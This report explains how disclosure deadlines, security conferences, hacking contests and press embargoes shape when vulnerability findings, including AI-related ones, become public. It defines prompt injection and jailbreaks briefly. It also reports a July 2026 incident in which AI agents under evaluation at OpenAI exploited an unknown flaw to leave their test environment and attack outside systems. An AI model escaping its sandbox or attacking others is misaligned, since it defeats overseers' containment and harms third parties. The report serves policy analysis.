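# How security conferences and news coverage affect when AI security findings become public

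## How a security finding becomes public

Vulnerability disclosure means telling other people about a security flaw, which includes deciding whom to tell, in what order and when. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner forbids, such as reading another customer's files or running programs on somebody else's server. The usual practice is coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), in which whoever finds the flaw first tells the company or project that can fix it, then publishes on an agreed date or after a set deadline, commonly 90 days. *A State-Based Model for Multi-Party Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure (MPCVD)* (Householder and Spring, 2022) describes CVD as the consensus response to the continuing discovery of vulnerabilities in software. The main alternative, full disclosure, means publishing immediately, without waiting for a fix.

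The progress of the fix is the obvious basis for deciding when to publish a security finding, but other events can also affect the date. The finder may have a talk booked at Black Hat or DEF CON, the big security conferences held in August. A company may have a product to launch, a regulator may want a report within a day, or someone may leak the finding. In event-tied disclosure, someone chooses the publication date to match a conference, launch or news story, regardless of the state of the fix.

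AI has added new systems to find flaws in and new ways of finding them. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) counted 89,749 new records from January to October 2026 in CVE, the public catalogue that gives each disclosed vulnerability an identifier, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the year's total passed 100,000 on 13 November. Nobody knows how much of the rise is due to AI. Only 2,290 of the 2026 records list an AI system as the finder, but that number is a minimum because most records list no tool at all.

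### The parties and the dates

FIRST, an international association of security response teams, sets out the standard roles in its *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020). The finder identifies the possible flaw and may be an academic, a hobbyist, a security firm or, lately, an AI company running its own model. The vendor, which may be a volunteer open-source project, makes the affected system and can fix it. A coordinator is an optional go-between who helps when the finder cannot reach the vendor or when dozens of vendors share the flaw. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done this work since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. Users have to install the fix, and attackers want to exploit the flaw before they do. FIRST's definitions don't include a role for journalists,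 although many users first learn of a flaw from a news story.

CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* distinguishes six events that can follow the discovery of a vulnerability: the vendor learns of it, a fix is ready, the fix is deployed, the public learns of the vulnerability, an exploit becomes public, and someone observes an attack. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. Attackers can use an unpublished exploit and may never use a published one, so the last two events need separate dates.

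Outsiders can see few of these dates. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) searched open, machine-readable records for all 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of attacks and noted which events had a date.

| Event | What happens | Share with a public date |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The finder identifies the flaw | 9.6% |
| Report | The vendor learns of it | 0% |
| Fix ready | The vendor has a fix that users could install | 15.7% |
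| Fix installed | Users run the fixed version | No public record |
| Publication | The public can learn of the flaw | 98.1% |
| First public exploit | Someone publishes a working method | 36.4% |
| First attack | Someone records an attack | 99.9% |

Some of these figures make the records look better than they are. The last is high because only vulnerabilities with evidence of attack were included, and 2,401 of those 3,756 attack dates are only the day a catalogue listed the vulnerability, which may be long after the attacks began. The discovery dates mostly show when Red Hat, a Linux distributor, heard about the flaw. The fix dates are for the first recorded patch from any publisher, often a distributor rather than the original maker.

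The order in which a vendor can fix a flaw and disclose it depends on how the software reaches its users. People who install a program themselves have to hear of a fix before they can apply it, so releasing the fix and telling the public are nearly the same act. The vendor of a hosted service runs the software itself, and CERT/CC points out that such a vendor can deploy a fix as soon as it has one, without telling anyone. Most people use AI chatbots as hosted services, so an AI company can often fix a flaw before deciding whether to disclose it.

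### What secrecy buys and what it costs

The case for secrecy is that if a finder publishes before a fix exists, attackers can start work immediately, while most users can do little except switch the product off. Red Hat justifies its own periods of secrecy as time to develop, test and package a fix. There is evidence that publication draws attackers. A 2012 study by Bilge and Dumitraş, summarised by Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, used data from 11 million computers to identify 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before disclosure. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000-fold. The sample is small and the figure is a maximum, but an increase of that size is hard to attribute to chance.

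The same 18 vulnerabilities are also evidence against secrecy. Attackers had been exploiting them for 312 days on average before the public heard anything, and during that time the victims had no reason to check their logs or turn off the affected feature. Secrecy protects users only while attackers do not know about the flaw, and they may learn of it through a leak or through rediscovery, when someone else finds it independently. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with the US National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts, warns that long periods of secrecy do not necessarily reduce risk, because others may rediscover the flaw, and that leaks are more likely when many parties are involved. Secrecy also takes pressure off slow vendors. FIRST lists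 the wish to pressure vendors, along with profit and fame, among the reasons finders publish early.

Some practitioners no longer think vulnerability reports deserve special treatment. Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for Go, Google's programming language, told new members that reports deserved it because the reporter was offering scarce insight and the confidentiality needed to ship a fix before attackers shipped an exploit. Valsorda (2026) withdraws that advice in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*. He argues that attackers no longer need to read a disclosure because they can ask a language model to find the same flaw. He bases this argument on experience and offers no measurements. He also acknowledges that attackers face the same bottleneck as maintainers, since both have to sort real flaws from false ones.

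### Two things called an embargo

During a disclosure embargo, people who know of a flaw agree to keep it secret while the vendor prepares a fix. Under a press embargo, reporters get a story early and agree to publish it at a set time. People call both "the embargo", and both may end at the same time when a company briefs reporters about a flaw before the fix comes out.

If a fix is ready a week early, a disclosure embargo ought to end because it is no longer needed, but a press embargo could continue, since its purpose is to give reporters time to prepare and the source its coverage all at once. Breaking a press embargo deprives rival reporters of a scoop, while breaking a disclosure embargo may expose a flaw to attackers before users can close it. Red Hat responds to leaks of this second kind by publishing immediately, so that customers at least know of the risk. A press embargo can also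 endanger a disclosure embargo, because every reporter briefed on an unfixed flaw is one more person who could reveal it.

### Four kinds of AI finding

"AI security finding" covers several things that become public on different timelines, and the terms for them vary. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "flaw" as the broadest term, for anything that allows a breach of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. It uses "incident" only for a real event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation.

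**A flaw in an AI product** is the kind of finding closest to ordinary computer security. Chatbots, coding assistants and email agents are software that the vendor can usually change. A typical example is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the system obeys the attacker. It has been less certain that vendors would accept reports of such flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) compared vendors' disclosure policies with the research literature. Academics published the first attack for copying a model through its public interface in 2016, but no vendor clearly said it wanted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The delay was much shorter for prompt injection and jailbreaks. If a report falls outside a vendor's policy, the finder has nobody to agree a publication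 date with.

**A jailbreak** is an input that gets an AI model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, such as giving instructions for making a weapon. The attacker is the user, and the people at risk may never have used the product. The fix is less definite than a software patch because a reworded prompt may still get through after the vendor trains the model against the original or filters it out. One jailbreak can work on models from several companies, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to their competitors, so the finder has to notify each company separately. Many finders instead post on social media, "sometimes irresponsibly," according to Longpre and colleagues.

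**When an AI finds a flaw in other software or in cryptography**, the AI company has an unusual interest in the finding, because announcing it both warns the software's owners and advertises the model. The company therefore has its own launch date to consider as well as the vendor's schedule for repairs. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, and it restricted the model to selected partners. Vendors may also receive more reports than they can handle. Lbath and colleagues studied programmes that send reports in bulk to outside maintainers and found that the maintainers had fixed between 5 and 26 percent of them. With cryptography, there may be no single vendor to tell, since thousands of products use the same algorithm and the remedy can be to replace it in all of them.

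**An incident in which an AI system itself did harm** is a past event rather than a flaw awaiting a patch. In July 2026, during an evaluation at OpenAI, AI agents used a previously unknown vulnerability to leave their test environment and attacked several systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company that knows most about such an incident is also the one it embarrasses. Silence in these cases does less to hold off attackers and more to keep victims uninformed, which is one reason lawmakers take an interest. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to report vulnerabilities and incidents. *Policy Pulse* (2026) lists deadlines of 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days. Reporting to the authorities does not by itself make a finding public. The July case also belongs partly under the previous heading, because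 the agents escaped through a flaw that somebody then had to fix.

### What another day would have changed

It is more useful to ask what defenders would have gained or lost if a finding had come out on another day than to argue about whether disclosing it was good manners. The first question has an answer, at least in principle, but arguments about disclosure easily turn into the second.

One approach is to compare the order of events with what chance would produce. CERT/CC's six events can be arranged in 720 orders, but only 120 of these can happen, because a vendor must know of a flaw before it can prepare a fix, and the fix must exist before anyone can install it. If those 120 were equally likely, the fix would be ready before publication in half of them, and users would have installed it before publication, a public exploit and any attack in 6, or 5 percent. Householder and Spring derive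 a baseline of this kind from a fuller model and use it to judge disclosure practice. By the simpler count here, a disclosure programme that had the fix ready before publication in half its cases would have done no better than chance.

The order of events doesn't show how long users stayed exposed, so the dates matter too. Suppose a vendor has a fix ready on 1 June, the finder has a conference talk on 6 August, and they agree to hold everything until the talk. Users then go 66 days without a fix that already exists. The harm depends on whether anyone else has found the flaw. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that others rediscover about 5.7 percent of privately held vulnerabilities in a year, or about 1 percent over 66 days. At that rate the wait adds little risk, and it might even reduce overall harm if the publicity got many more people to install the fix. If Valsorda is right about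 language models, the estimate is out of date and the wait could be much riskier.

If the talk stays on 6 August but the fix slips to 20 August, the flaw is public for 14 days before anyone can patch it. Whether that is a long time depends on how fast attackers move, and sources disagree on whether they are getting faster. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) presents data in which the median time from disclosure to first exploit falls from 771 days for the vulnerabilities of 2018 to zero for those of 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) also reports that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation. Lbath and colleagues find no such shift. Among vulnerabilities that CISA listed as attacked within 90 days of their CVE record, the median gap was 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026.

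Part of the fall in the median from 771 days is probably an artefact. Vulnerabilities from 2018 have had years to be exploited for the first time, but the data can't yet include a 2025 vulnerability that attackers will first use in 2028. Missing these late exploits lowers the median for recent years. Lbath and colleagues apply the same 90-day window to every year, which makes their measure a better guide to the trend, though it misses attacks that nobody detected. Either way, two weeks without a fix is long enough for attackers who move quickly.

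The date on which a vendor first learned of a flaw is the hardest to find. Without it, an outsider cannot tell whether the vendor fixed the flaw within a week or delayed disclosure until a convenient date. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) uses the number of days between the reservation of a CVE identifier and its publication as a proxy for this delay. Vendors reserve an identifier once they have accepted a report or confirmed a flaw, so the vendor knew about the flaw for at least that long before the public did. Outsiders can learn why the flaw became public on a particular day only if someone involved publishes the correspondence or talks about it.

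## Disclosure deadlines and how they set the date

A disclosure deadline is the date on which the finder of a flaw will publish it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. Without a deadline, a vendor saves money by putting off a fix, while most of the harm from the delay falls on users who don't know about the flaw. With a deadline, the vendor bears some of that harm, because its customers will read about the flaw if the fix is late.

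Carrying out the threat to publish an unfixed flaw may hurt the people the finder wants to protect, so a vendor could reasonably guess that the finder will back down. Finders therefore announce one rule for every vendor in advance, so that backing down once would weaken all their later deadlines. The best-known rule belongs to Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, including Google's own. Google Project Zero (2019), a policy page last updated in July 2025, counts 10 extensions in 2,103 cases.

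A disclosure deadline sets how long a finder must wait before publishing, but the finder chooses when to start the wait by reporting the flaw. A finder who reports a flaw on 8 May with a 90-day deadline can publish on 6 August, which suits anyone speaking at the Black Hat conference in early August.

### From mailing lists to 90 days

In the 1990s, many people who found security flaws posted them to public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which started in 1993, without giving vendors any time to fix them. They often included a working exploit. Some did so because vendors had ignored their private reports, and because CERT/CC held reports back until vendors had fixes. In October 2000, CERT/CC began publishing flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch was available.

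Many finders still let the vendor choose the disclosure date. Open Source Security's *Vulnerability economics* (2026) describes how companies given that freedom tended to call the vulnerability an ordinary bug or argue its severity down from critical to low. Google's researchers had followed vendors' timetables for more than a decade before Project Zero began in 2014. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. Project Zero calls that older arrangement "coordinated vulnerability disclosure", though the term usually also covers disclosure with deadlines. The new team gave vendors 90 days. It also removed the incentive to play a flaw down, because if a vendor says it won't fix something, Project Zero treats the report as an ordinary bug and publishes it.

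The deadline soon conflicted with vendors' release schedules. In January 2015 Google published a Windows flaw two days before the monthly update in which Microsoft planned to fix it. MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reports that the next month Project Zero added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors that name a release date in advance, and stopped letting deadlines fall on weekends and public holidays.

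Later changes mostly concerned the time users need to install a fix. The table shows how these changes affect the disclosure date of a flaw that the vendor fixes 20 days after the report.

| From | Project Zero's practice | When the details come out |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Publish after the fix or at 90 days, at the team's discretion | Between day 20 and day 90 |
| 2015 | Add up to 14 days' grace for a scheduled fix | Between day 20 and day 90 |
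| 2020 | Wait the full 90 days by default | Day 90 |
| 2021 | Publish 30 days after a fix | Day 50 |
| 2025 | Also announce within about a week that a report exists | Day 50 |

The 2020 rule, which ITPro's *Google's Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures* describes, was supposed to reward early fixes. If a vendor finished a patch on day 20, its users would have 70 days to install it before Project Zero published the details. But Project Zero's Willis (2021) reports no significant shift in how long patches took, and vendors kept complaining that details came out before most users had updated. The team therefore set an explicit installation period of 30 days. It also considered cutting the time for fixes to 60 days, but thought the change too abrupt.

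Under the current rule, a vendor that commits to releasing a fix on day 100 can get the grace period, and Project Zero publishes the details by day 120. If the vendor expects to need more than 104 days, Project Zero publishes them on day 90. For flaws that attackers are already using, the deadline is 7 days, with a 3-day grace period.

The 2025 trial addresses a delay that the earlier rules did not cover. When a chip company fixes a driver, the phone maker still has to add the fix to its own software before phone owners can install it. Willis (2025) calls this delay the upstream patch gap. To warn downstream companies, Project Zero now announces the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline, without technical details. Big Sleep, an AI vulnerability-finding project that the team runs with Google DeepMind, joined the trial. Willis expects that knowing a flaw exists somewhere in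 a large product won't meaningfully help attackers, since every such product has flaws. He concedes that the announcement brings unwelcome attention and little benefit to a vendor with no downstream companies.

The trial was still running in November 2026. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page lists fix times for 57 reports from that year. The median is 42 days, and only three fixes took longer than 90, but these figures leave out slow cases still in progress. Six other reports had passed their deadlines unfixed as of 3 November. Five of those concerned Google's own products, Android or Pixel, and the oldest dated from 17 March.

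### Why a vendor waits too long

Economists have a model of this bargaining. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, describe a social planner, standing in for a body like CERT/CC, who chooses a protected period T before publication. The vendor then chooses τ, the time at which it releases a patch. Developing the patch costs C(τ), which falls if the vendor takes longer, because a rushed job costs more. Attacks cost users L(τ, T), which rises as the patch gets later. The vendor bears only a fraction λ of the users' loss, through damage to its reputation and sales. The two therefore minimise different totals:

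- Vendor: C(τ) + λL(τ, T)
- Social planner: C(τ) + L(τ, T)

The vendor keeps waiting as long as another day saves it more in development costs than its share, λ, of the extra harm. The planner counts all the harm, so it would stop waiting sooner. If λ were 1, both would stop at the same time.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, development cost is inversely proportional to the time taken, users lose the same amount every day until the patch, and the vendor bears a quarter of that loss (λ = 1/4). The vendor's preferred time is then 1/√λ = 2 times the one that is best for everyone together. If day 45 is best for everyone, the vendor will release the patch on day 90.

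If publication makes the daily loss four times as large, because more attackers know about the flaw, the vendor's quarter share after publication equals the whole loss before it. A deadline on day 45 is then just enough to get the patch out on day 45. If publication only doubles the loss, the vendor will not release the patch before about day 64, whatever the deadline. A planner who publishes on day 45 in that case exposes users to 19 days of heavier attacks and gets the patch no sooner than by publishing on day 64.

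So the best deadline can be much shorter than the vendor wants but still longer than zero. Arora and colleagues also find that a longer protected period doesn't always produce a better patch. If some users can protect themselves without a patch, for example by switching a feature off, the planner should publish earlier. In practice, however, finders don't know λ, how much the patch will cost, or how many attackers publication will attract.

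### Whether publication speeds up fixes

Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues (2010) tested part of this theory in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. Using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that then ran Bugtraq, they estimated that publishing a flaw made a vendor that had not yet patched it nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If a vendor had a steady 1 percent chance of releasing its patch each day, publication would cut the median wait from about ten weeks to four. Open-source vendors released patches faster than closed-source ones, and vendors responded faster to severe flaws.

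This is good evidence that vendors can work faster than they do without public scrutiny. It is less direct evidence for deadlines, because it measures what happens after publication, and a deadline is meant to make publication unnecessary. Finders also didn't publish at random. Some may have published because a patch was nearly ready, which would make the effect of publication look larger, and others because a vendor had stalled, which would make it look smaller.

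Between February 2015, when its grace period began, and July 2025, Project Zero counted 1,927 reports that vendors had fixed or whose deadlines had expired. Vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period. The team published the remaining 60 without a fix. One vendor's response time fell by 40 percent over seven years, and another began releasing security updates twice as often.

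Those results come from the team that wrote the policy, and they have no comparison group, so software companies may have become faster at fixing flaws for other reasons. Project Zero also understands that some vendors put its reports ahead of reports without deadlines. To that extent, its flaws were fixed faster because other people's were fixed more slowly, and the advantage would disappear if every finder set a deadline.

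### Separating skill from luck

A vendor may have a fix ready before publication because everyone handled the case well or because nobody else happened to notice the flaw. In *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?*, Householder and Spring (2022) try to distinguish skill from luck by working out what chance alone would produce, using a model based on CERT/CC's six events.

The vendor must learn of a flaw before a fix is ready, and the fix must be ready before it is installed, which leaves 120 possible orders of events. CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* adds two rules that reduce these to 70 valid histories. If the public learns of a flaw before the vendor does, the vendor must learn of it next, because vendors also read the news. If an exploit becomes public before the flaw does, the public must learn of the flaw next.

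At each step, the model gives every event that could come next the same chance, so the 70 histories aren't equally likely. At the start, the next event could be the vendor learning of the flaw, the public learning of it, someone publishing an exploit, or an attack. The second and third make the flaw public, so the vendor has a 1 in 3 chance of learning of it before the public does. Either one could also happen before the fix is ready, or before users install it. The chance that the fix is ready before the flaw is public is therefore 1 in 9, and the chance that users have installed it by then is 1 in 27. CERT/CC's *Reasoning over Possible Histories* gives these as 0.111 and 0.037.

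That baseline is much lower than the one-half that comes from treating the 120 orders as equally likely, so a disclosure programme that has a fix ready before publication in half its cases looks better than chance. Householder and Spring measure skill as the observed rate minus the chance rate, divided by 1 minus the chance rate. A score of 0 means no better than luck, and 1 means success every time. The programme that succeeds in half its cases scores 0.44. Vendors fixed the flaws in 96.9 percent of Project Zero's 1,927 reports before the details came out, which gives a score of 0.97.

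The model can also score a single case. CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories* lists 12 pairs of events that are better in one order than the other. The least obvious preference is for an exploit to become public before any attack. CERT/CC reasons that attackers have a greater advantage when they alone have the method, but it isn't recommending that people publish exploits.

Suppose a finder reports a flaw on 4 March with a 90-day deadline. The vendor has no fix ready by the deadline, so the finder publishes a description on 2 June. The vendor releases a fix on 25 June, someone posts an exploit on 1 July, the first attack follows on 10 July, and users finish installing the fix in September. The score for an order of events is −ln(f), where f is how often that order would be expected by chance, so rarer orders score higher.

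| Preferred order | Frequency by chance | Points in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor learns before the public | 0.333 | 1.10 |
| Vendor learns before a public exploit | 0.667 | 0.41 |
| Vendor learns before an attack | 0.750 | 0.29 |
| Fix ready before the public learns | 0.111 | 0 |
| Fix ready before a public exploit | 0.333 | 1.10 |
| Fix ready before an attack | 0.375 | 0.98 |
| Fix installed before the public learns | 0.037 | 0 |
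| Fix installed before a public exploit | 0.167 | 0 |
| Fix installed before an attack | 0.187 | 0 |
| Public learns before a public exploit | 0.500 | 0.69 |
| Public learns before an attack | 0.667 | 0.41 |
| Public exploit before an attack | 0.500 | 0.69 |

The case meets 8 of the 12 preferences and scores about 5.7, against 14.6 for a perfect history. If the vendor had finished the fix on 1 June and everything else had stayed the same, the score would have been 7.9. (CERT/CC also ranks all 70 histories, but its ranks match a different score, the sum of 1 − f, and the two formulas put some histories in a different order.)

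The model uses only the order of events, so a finder who always waits for the vendor's fix before publishing scores a perfect 1 on the measure of fixes that come before publication, even if each fix takes two years. Project Zero's 0.97 partly reflects its own rule of waiting up to 104 days. The model also assumes equal chances, but nobody has shown that an attack is as likely to come next as a fix.

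### Objections to deadlines

Critics can fairly call any particular deadline arbitrary. The model of Arora and colleagues implies a different best date for each flaw, and finders have used deadlines of 7, 45 and 90 days. Private open-source security lists allow at most 14 days, and Anthropic has its own deadlines for flaws its models find. The usual defense is that a fixed deadline is predictable and hard to argue with, whereas a finder who negotiates each case has to rely on the vendor's account of how difficult the fix is. This supports having a standard deadline, but not 90 days in particular. Project Zero did not try 60 days because it expected vendors to find the change abrupt, but its recent median of 42 days suggests that many vendors could meet a 60-day deadline.

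Some fixes take longer. Project Zero's 10 exceptions include 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, a group of flaws in processor designs, and 174 days for one of the flaws it found in Samsung's Exynos modems. For the rest, it argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws makes little difference to attackers, because a report usually covers only one part of an exploit chain, and anyone able to build the other parts could probably have found another flaw to use. The team admits that some attackers wait for disclosed flaws that need little extra work, and the argument is weaker for these attackers. It also depends on exploit-building being slow, skilled work, which is less true now that AI models can do some of it.

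Long extensions also have risks, especially when many companies share a flaw. Jericho (2026), in *Vulnerability embargos are dead*, notes that some vendors commit their fix publicly before the others are ready. Project Zero usually refuses to share its reports with other affected organisations because it has seen such arrangements cause leaks and slow down patches.

Slow patch installation is the hardest problem, because a vendor can meet its deadline and still leave most users exposed. Project Zero responds by withholding the flaw's description for an extra 30 days. It doesn't wait longer because attackers study patches to find the flaws they fix, so the delay mainly affects defenders, who have less time for that analysis. Jericho makes the same point about vendors that fix flaws silently. On this view, the 30 days protect users from less capable attackers but not from those who can work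 from the patch.

The 30 days also start when Project Zero marks a report as fixed, which may be well before the fix reaches anyone's phone. Its tracker has a column for the first known date a user's device received the fix, but the entry is "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 reports.

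## How the conference calendar sets the date

A finder can start a 90-day deadline on any day, but conference organisers fix their dates in advance. Three security events take place in Las Vegas in the same week every August: Black Hat, which draws companies with money to spend; DEF CON, which is bigger, cheaper and less formal; and BSidesLV, a smaller community conference. Anyone who wanted to speak at Black Hat on 5 August 2026 had to propose the talk by 20 March, according to a member of its review board in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Blackhat and Human Factors*. Few finders can know that early whether the vendor will have a fix by August.

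### From proposal to published slides

For its London event on 9 and 10 December, Black Hat (2026) requires speakers to submit an abstract of 75 to 300 words, three takeaways and a detailed outline. If the talk reveals a new vulnerability, they must also describe how it works and which systems it affects. The reviewers therefore learn about the flaw months before the public, and before the vendor if the finder hasn't yet reported it. In 2021 the review boards had nearly 70 members, all with access to every submission under a confidentiality agreement, according to Black Hat's *Briefings Call for Papers* (2021).

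The abstract of a talk becomes public first. On its London form, Black Hat asks speakers whether it may publish the abstract as soon as the board accepts the talk. If a speaker agrees, the abstract may appear online from 1 August, 130 days before the event; otherwise, the organisers message the speaker before publishing anything. For Las Vegas, Black Hat (2026) announced more than 100 talks on 2 June, 64 days before the first of them.

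Black Hat also promotes talks to reporters. On 25 February, 57 days before the talks at its Singapore event, Black Hat (2026) issued a press release promising four zero-day vulnerabilities in Windows Admin Center, a Microsoft tool for managing servers. A zero-day is a flaw the vendor has had no time to fix. According to the release, the flaws could compromise both a company's own machines and its Azure cloud systems. Project Zero's defence of its own early announcements is weaker here, because Black Hat named one fairly small product and gave the number of flaws and what an attacker could do with them.

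The technical details come out with the talk or just after it. At its Singapore event, Black Hat posts slides, papers and tools by eight o'clock the next morning if the speaker provides them. *Hacker Summer Camp 2026* (2026), by the security company Semgrep, reports that videos of the 2025 Black Hat talks took seven months to reach the public, although pass holders could watch them sooner. About two thirds of that year's DEF CON programme never appeared on video.

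### What organisers ask about the vendor

On its submission form, Black Hat asks whether the speaker has disclosed the vulnerability, which vendors know about it, when those vendors were told and whether a patch exists. Black Hat says it "strongly supports coordinated disclosure," but it doesn't require speakers to wait for a patch or even to notify the vendor. In its 2021 call for submissions, it gave priority to new vulnerabilities and offered speakers free legal advice from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Some speakers have needed such advice when vendors went to court over a talk.

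DEF CON's rules are harder to summarise because the villages and communities that run its many rooms choose their own speakers. One of these groups, MEACS, was stricter than Black Hat in 2026. Its *Call for Speakers* required responsible disclosure and ruled out any embargo that the speaker could not clear before the event. DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack*, a digest of research from the 2024 conference, says only that finders disclosed the flaws it covers in advance "when appropriate". BSidesLV bans recording at one stage, Skytalks, so that people can present unfinished research or criticise a vendor. Its *Call For Papers* welcomes zero-days there.

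### Fitting 90 days to a fixed date

Venues differ a lot in how long they make a finder wait between proposing the work and presenting it.

| Venue | Submissions close | First day of talks or contest | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2026, first cycle | 26 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 | 351 |
| USENIX Security 2026, second cycle | 5 February 2026 | 12 August 2026 | 188 |
| Black Hat Europe 2026 | 22 July 2026 | 9 December 2026 | 140 |
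| Black Hat USA 2026 | 20 March 2026 | 5 August 2026 | 138 |
| Packet Hacking Village, DEF CON 2025 | 30 May 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 69 |
| Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 | 7 May 2026 | 14 May 2026 | 7 |

The village dates come from the Wall of Sheep, which runs the village. DEF CON's main stage has also worked to a short schedule. In *DEFCON One Five CfP in effect*, DEF CON's founder, The Dark Tangent (2007), gave speakers until 15 June to submit for a conference starting on 3 August.

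If a finder reports a flaw to the vendor on 7 May, a 90-day deadline ends on 5 August, the day of the talk. But if the finder described the flaw in a Black Hat proposal on 20 March, the reviewers knew about it 48 days before the vendor did. If the finder instead reports the flaw on 20 March, the deadline ends on 18 June, and the finder must either publish 48 days before the talk or give the vendor extra time.

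The gap is longer when a flaw is reported earlier. For a flaw reported on 1 February, the 90 days end on 2 May, and holding publication for the talk adds 95 days, for a total of 185. The Singapore event on 23 April would have fallen on day 81, but Black Hat was already advertising talks for it by 25 February. RSAC, the big trade conference in San Francisco, is another option in spring. The next conference's program is often full by the time a finder has something to present.

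Researchers have a reason to wait because Black Hat wants new material. On its form for speakers, the conference says that audiences "expect research they haven't seen before" and asks about any plans to publish elsewhere first, including in blogs and social media posts. Researchers can still report the flaw to the vendor, which can use the extra 95 days to fix it. If a fix ships in May, the wait only delays the explanation for users of a hosted chatbot, but people who install software themselves may not learn until August why the update was urgent. If there's no fix yet, the extra wait adds about a 1.5 percent chance that someone else will find the flaw, at the rate that Lbath and colleagues cite.

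A booked talk can also push a slow vendor to finish a patch. Vendors know that finders can extend a private deadline, but a talk in a published programme is much harder to withdraw, and the vendor's customers can read the abstract. A talk scheduled too late can have the opposite effect. A vendor that received a report on 1 February and expects publication on 2 May has less reason to finish by May if it learns that the finder is saving the flaw for a talk in August. Arora and colleagues showed that publication speeds up patches, but there seems to be no study of how often an approaching talk does.

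### A contest that pays for silence

Pwn2Own is a hacking contest in which people win money by breaking into fully updated products in front of judges. Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), a programme that buys vulnerabilities, runs the contest. The rules require flaws that nobody has published or reported to the vendor, though the organisers may accept a known flaw for a smaller prize. A contestant who reports a flaw early may therefore lose most of the prize money, whereas a Black Hat speaker can do so and still give the talk.

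After a successful attempt, the contestant immediately gives the ZDI a working exploit and a written explanation, which the ZDI passes to the vendor. Vendors then have 90 days before the ZDI publishes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Find 47 Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin*. For the Berlin contest of 14 to 16 May 2026, the 90 days ended between 12 and 14 August, the week after Black Hat.

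Vendors respond at different speeds. On 16 May a contestant broke into ESX, VMware's software for running many virtual machines on one server, and VMware released the fix 74 days later, on 29 July (VMware, 2026). Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, prepares for the contest in advance. *Firefox Security Response to pwn2own 2025* (2025) reports that Mozilla dealt with a flaw from the 2024 contest within 21 hours. A browser is easier to update than a server product, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to VMware.

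The Berlin contest offered $30,000 to $40,000 for breaking into AI coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Cursor), and had separate prizes for programs that run AI models on a user's own computer. It excluded jailbreaks that cross no security boundary. It also had far more entrants than it could fit. Close to 100 entries arrived in the last 72 hours of registration, and the ZDI turned away people with working exploits for the first time in the contest's 19 years, as Security Point Break's *Pwn2Own Finds an AI Problem of Its Own* (2026) reports. Dustin Childs of the ZDI blamed AI tools, which researchers had used both to find flaws and to write the paperwork. (Black Hat bans AI-generated text in proposals and allows each speaker five.)

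One of the people turned away, who uses the name ggwhyp, had a chain of Firefox flaws and reported them to Mozilla instead. Mozilla (2026) released fixes on 12 May, two days before the contest. Firefox users got these fixes sooner because the contest was full. Childs confirmed that the update eliminated other contestants' Firefox entries.

The lost entries also suggest that several people were holding back the same flaw at the same time, which is more overlap than a rediscovery rate of 5.7 percent a year would imply. Contestants are unusual because they all attack the same short list of products in the same months, now with similar AI tools, but other attackers are interested in those products too.

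SecurityWeek's *Hackers Earn $1.3 Million at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) cites a report that some researchers turned away from the contest went to vendors, while others began publishing their exploits. One group reportedly had 86 vulnerabilities ready, in products including AI software such as PyTorch and Ollama, and began reporting them to vendors only after it was rejected. Security Point Break had not verified that figure. If it is correct, the contest had delayed the reporting of far more flaws than it had room to feature.

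### Academic papers, and the case of KRACK

Academic conferences take longer because other researchers review a full paper, but some can keep an accepted paper secret. The USENIX Security Symposium, one of the main academic venues in the field, lets authors request an embargo on the paper, its abstract, its title or the list of authors. In 2026, it released all embargoed papers on 12 August, the first day of the symposium, while registered attendees received the other papers earlier. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy publishes each paper as soon as the authors deliver the final version, within a month of acceptance, so the publication date depends more on the acceptance date than on the conference date.

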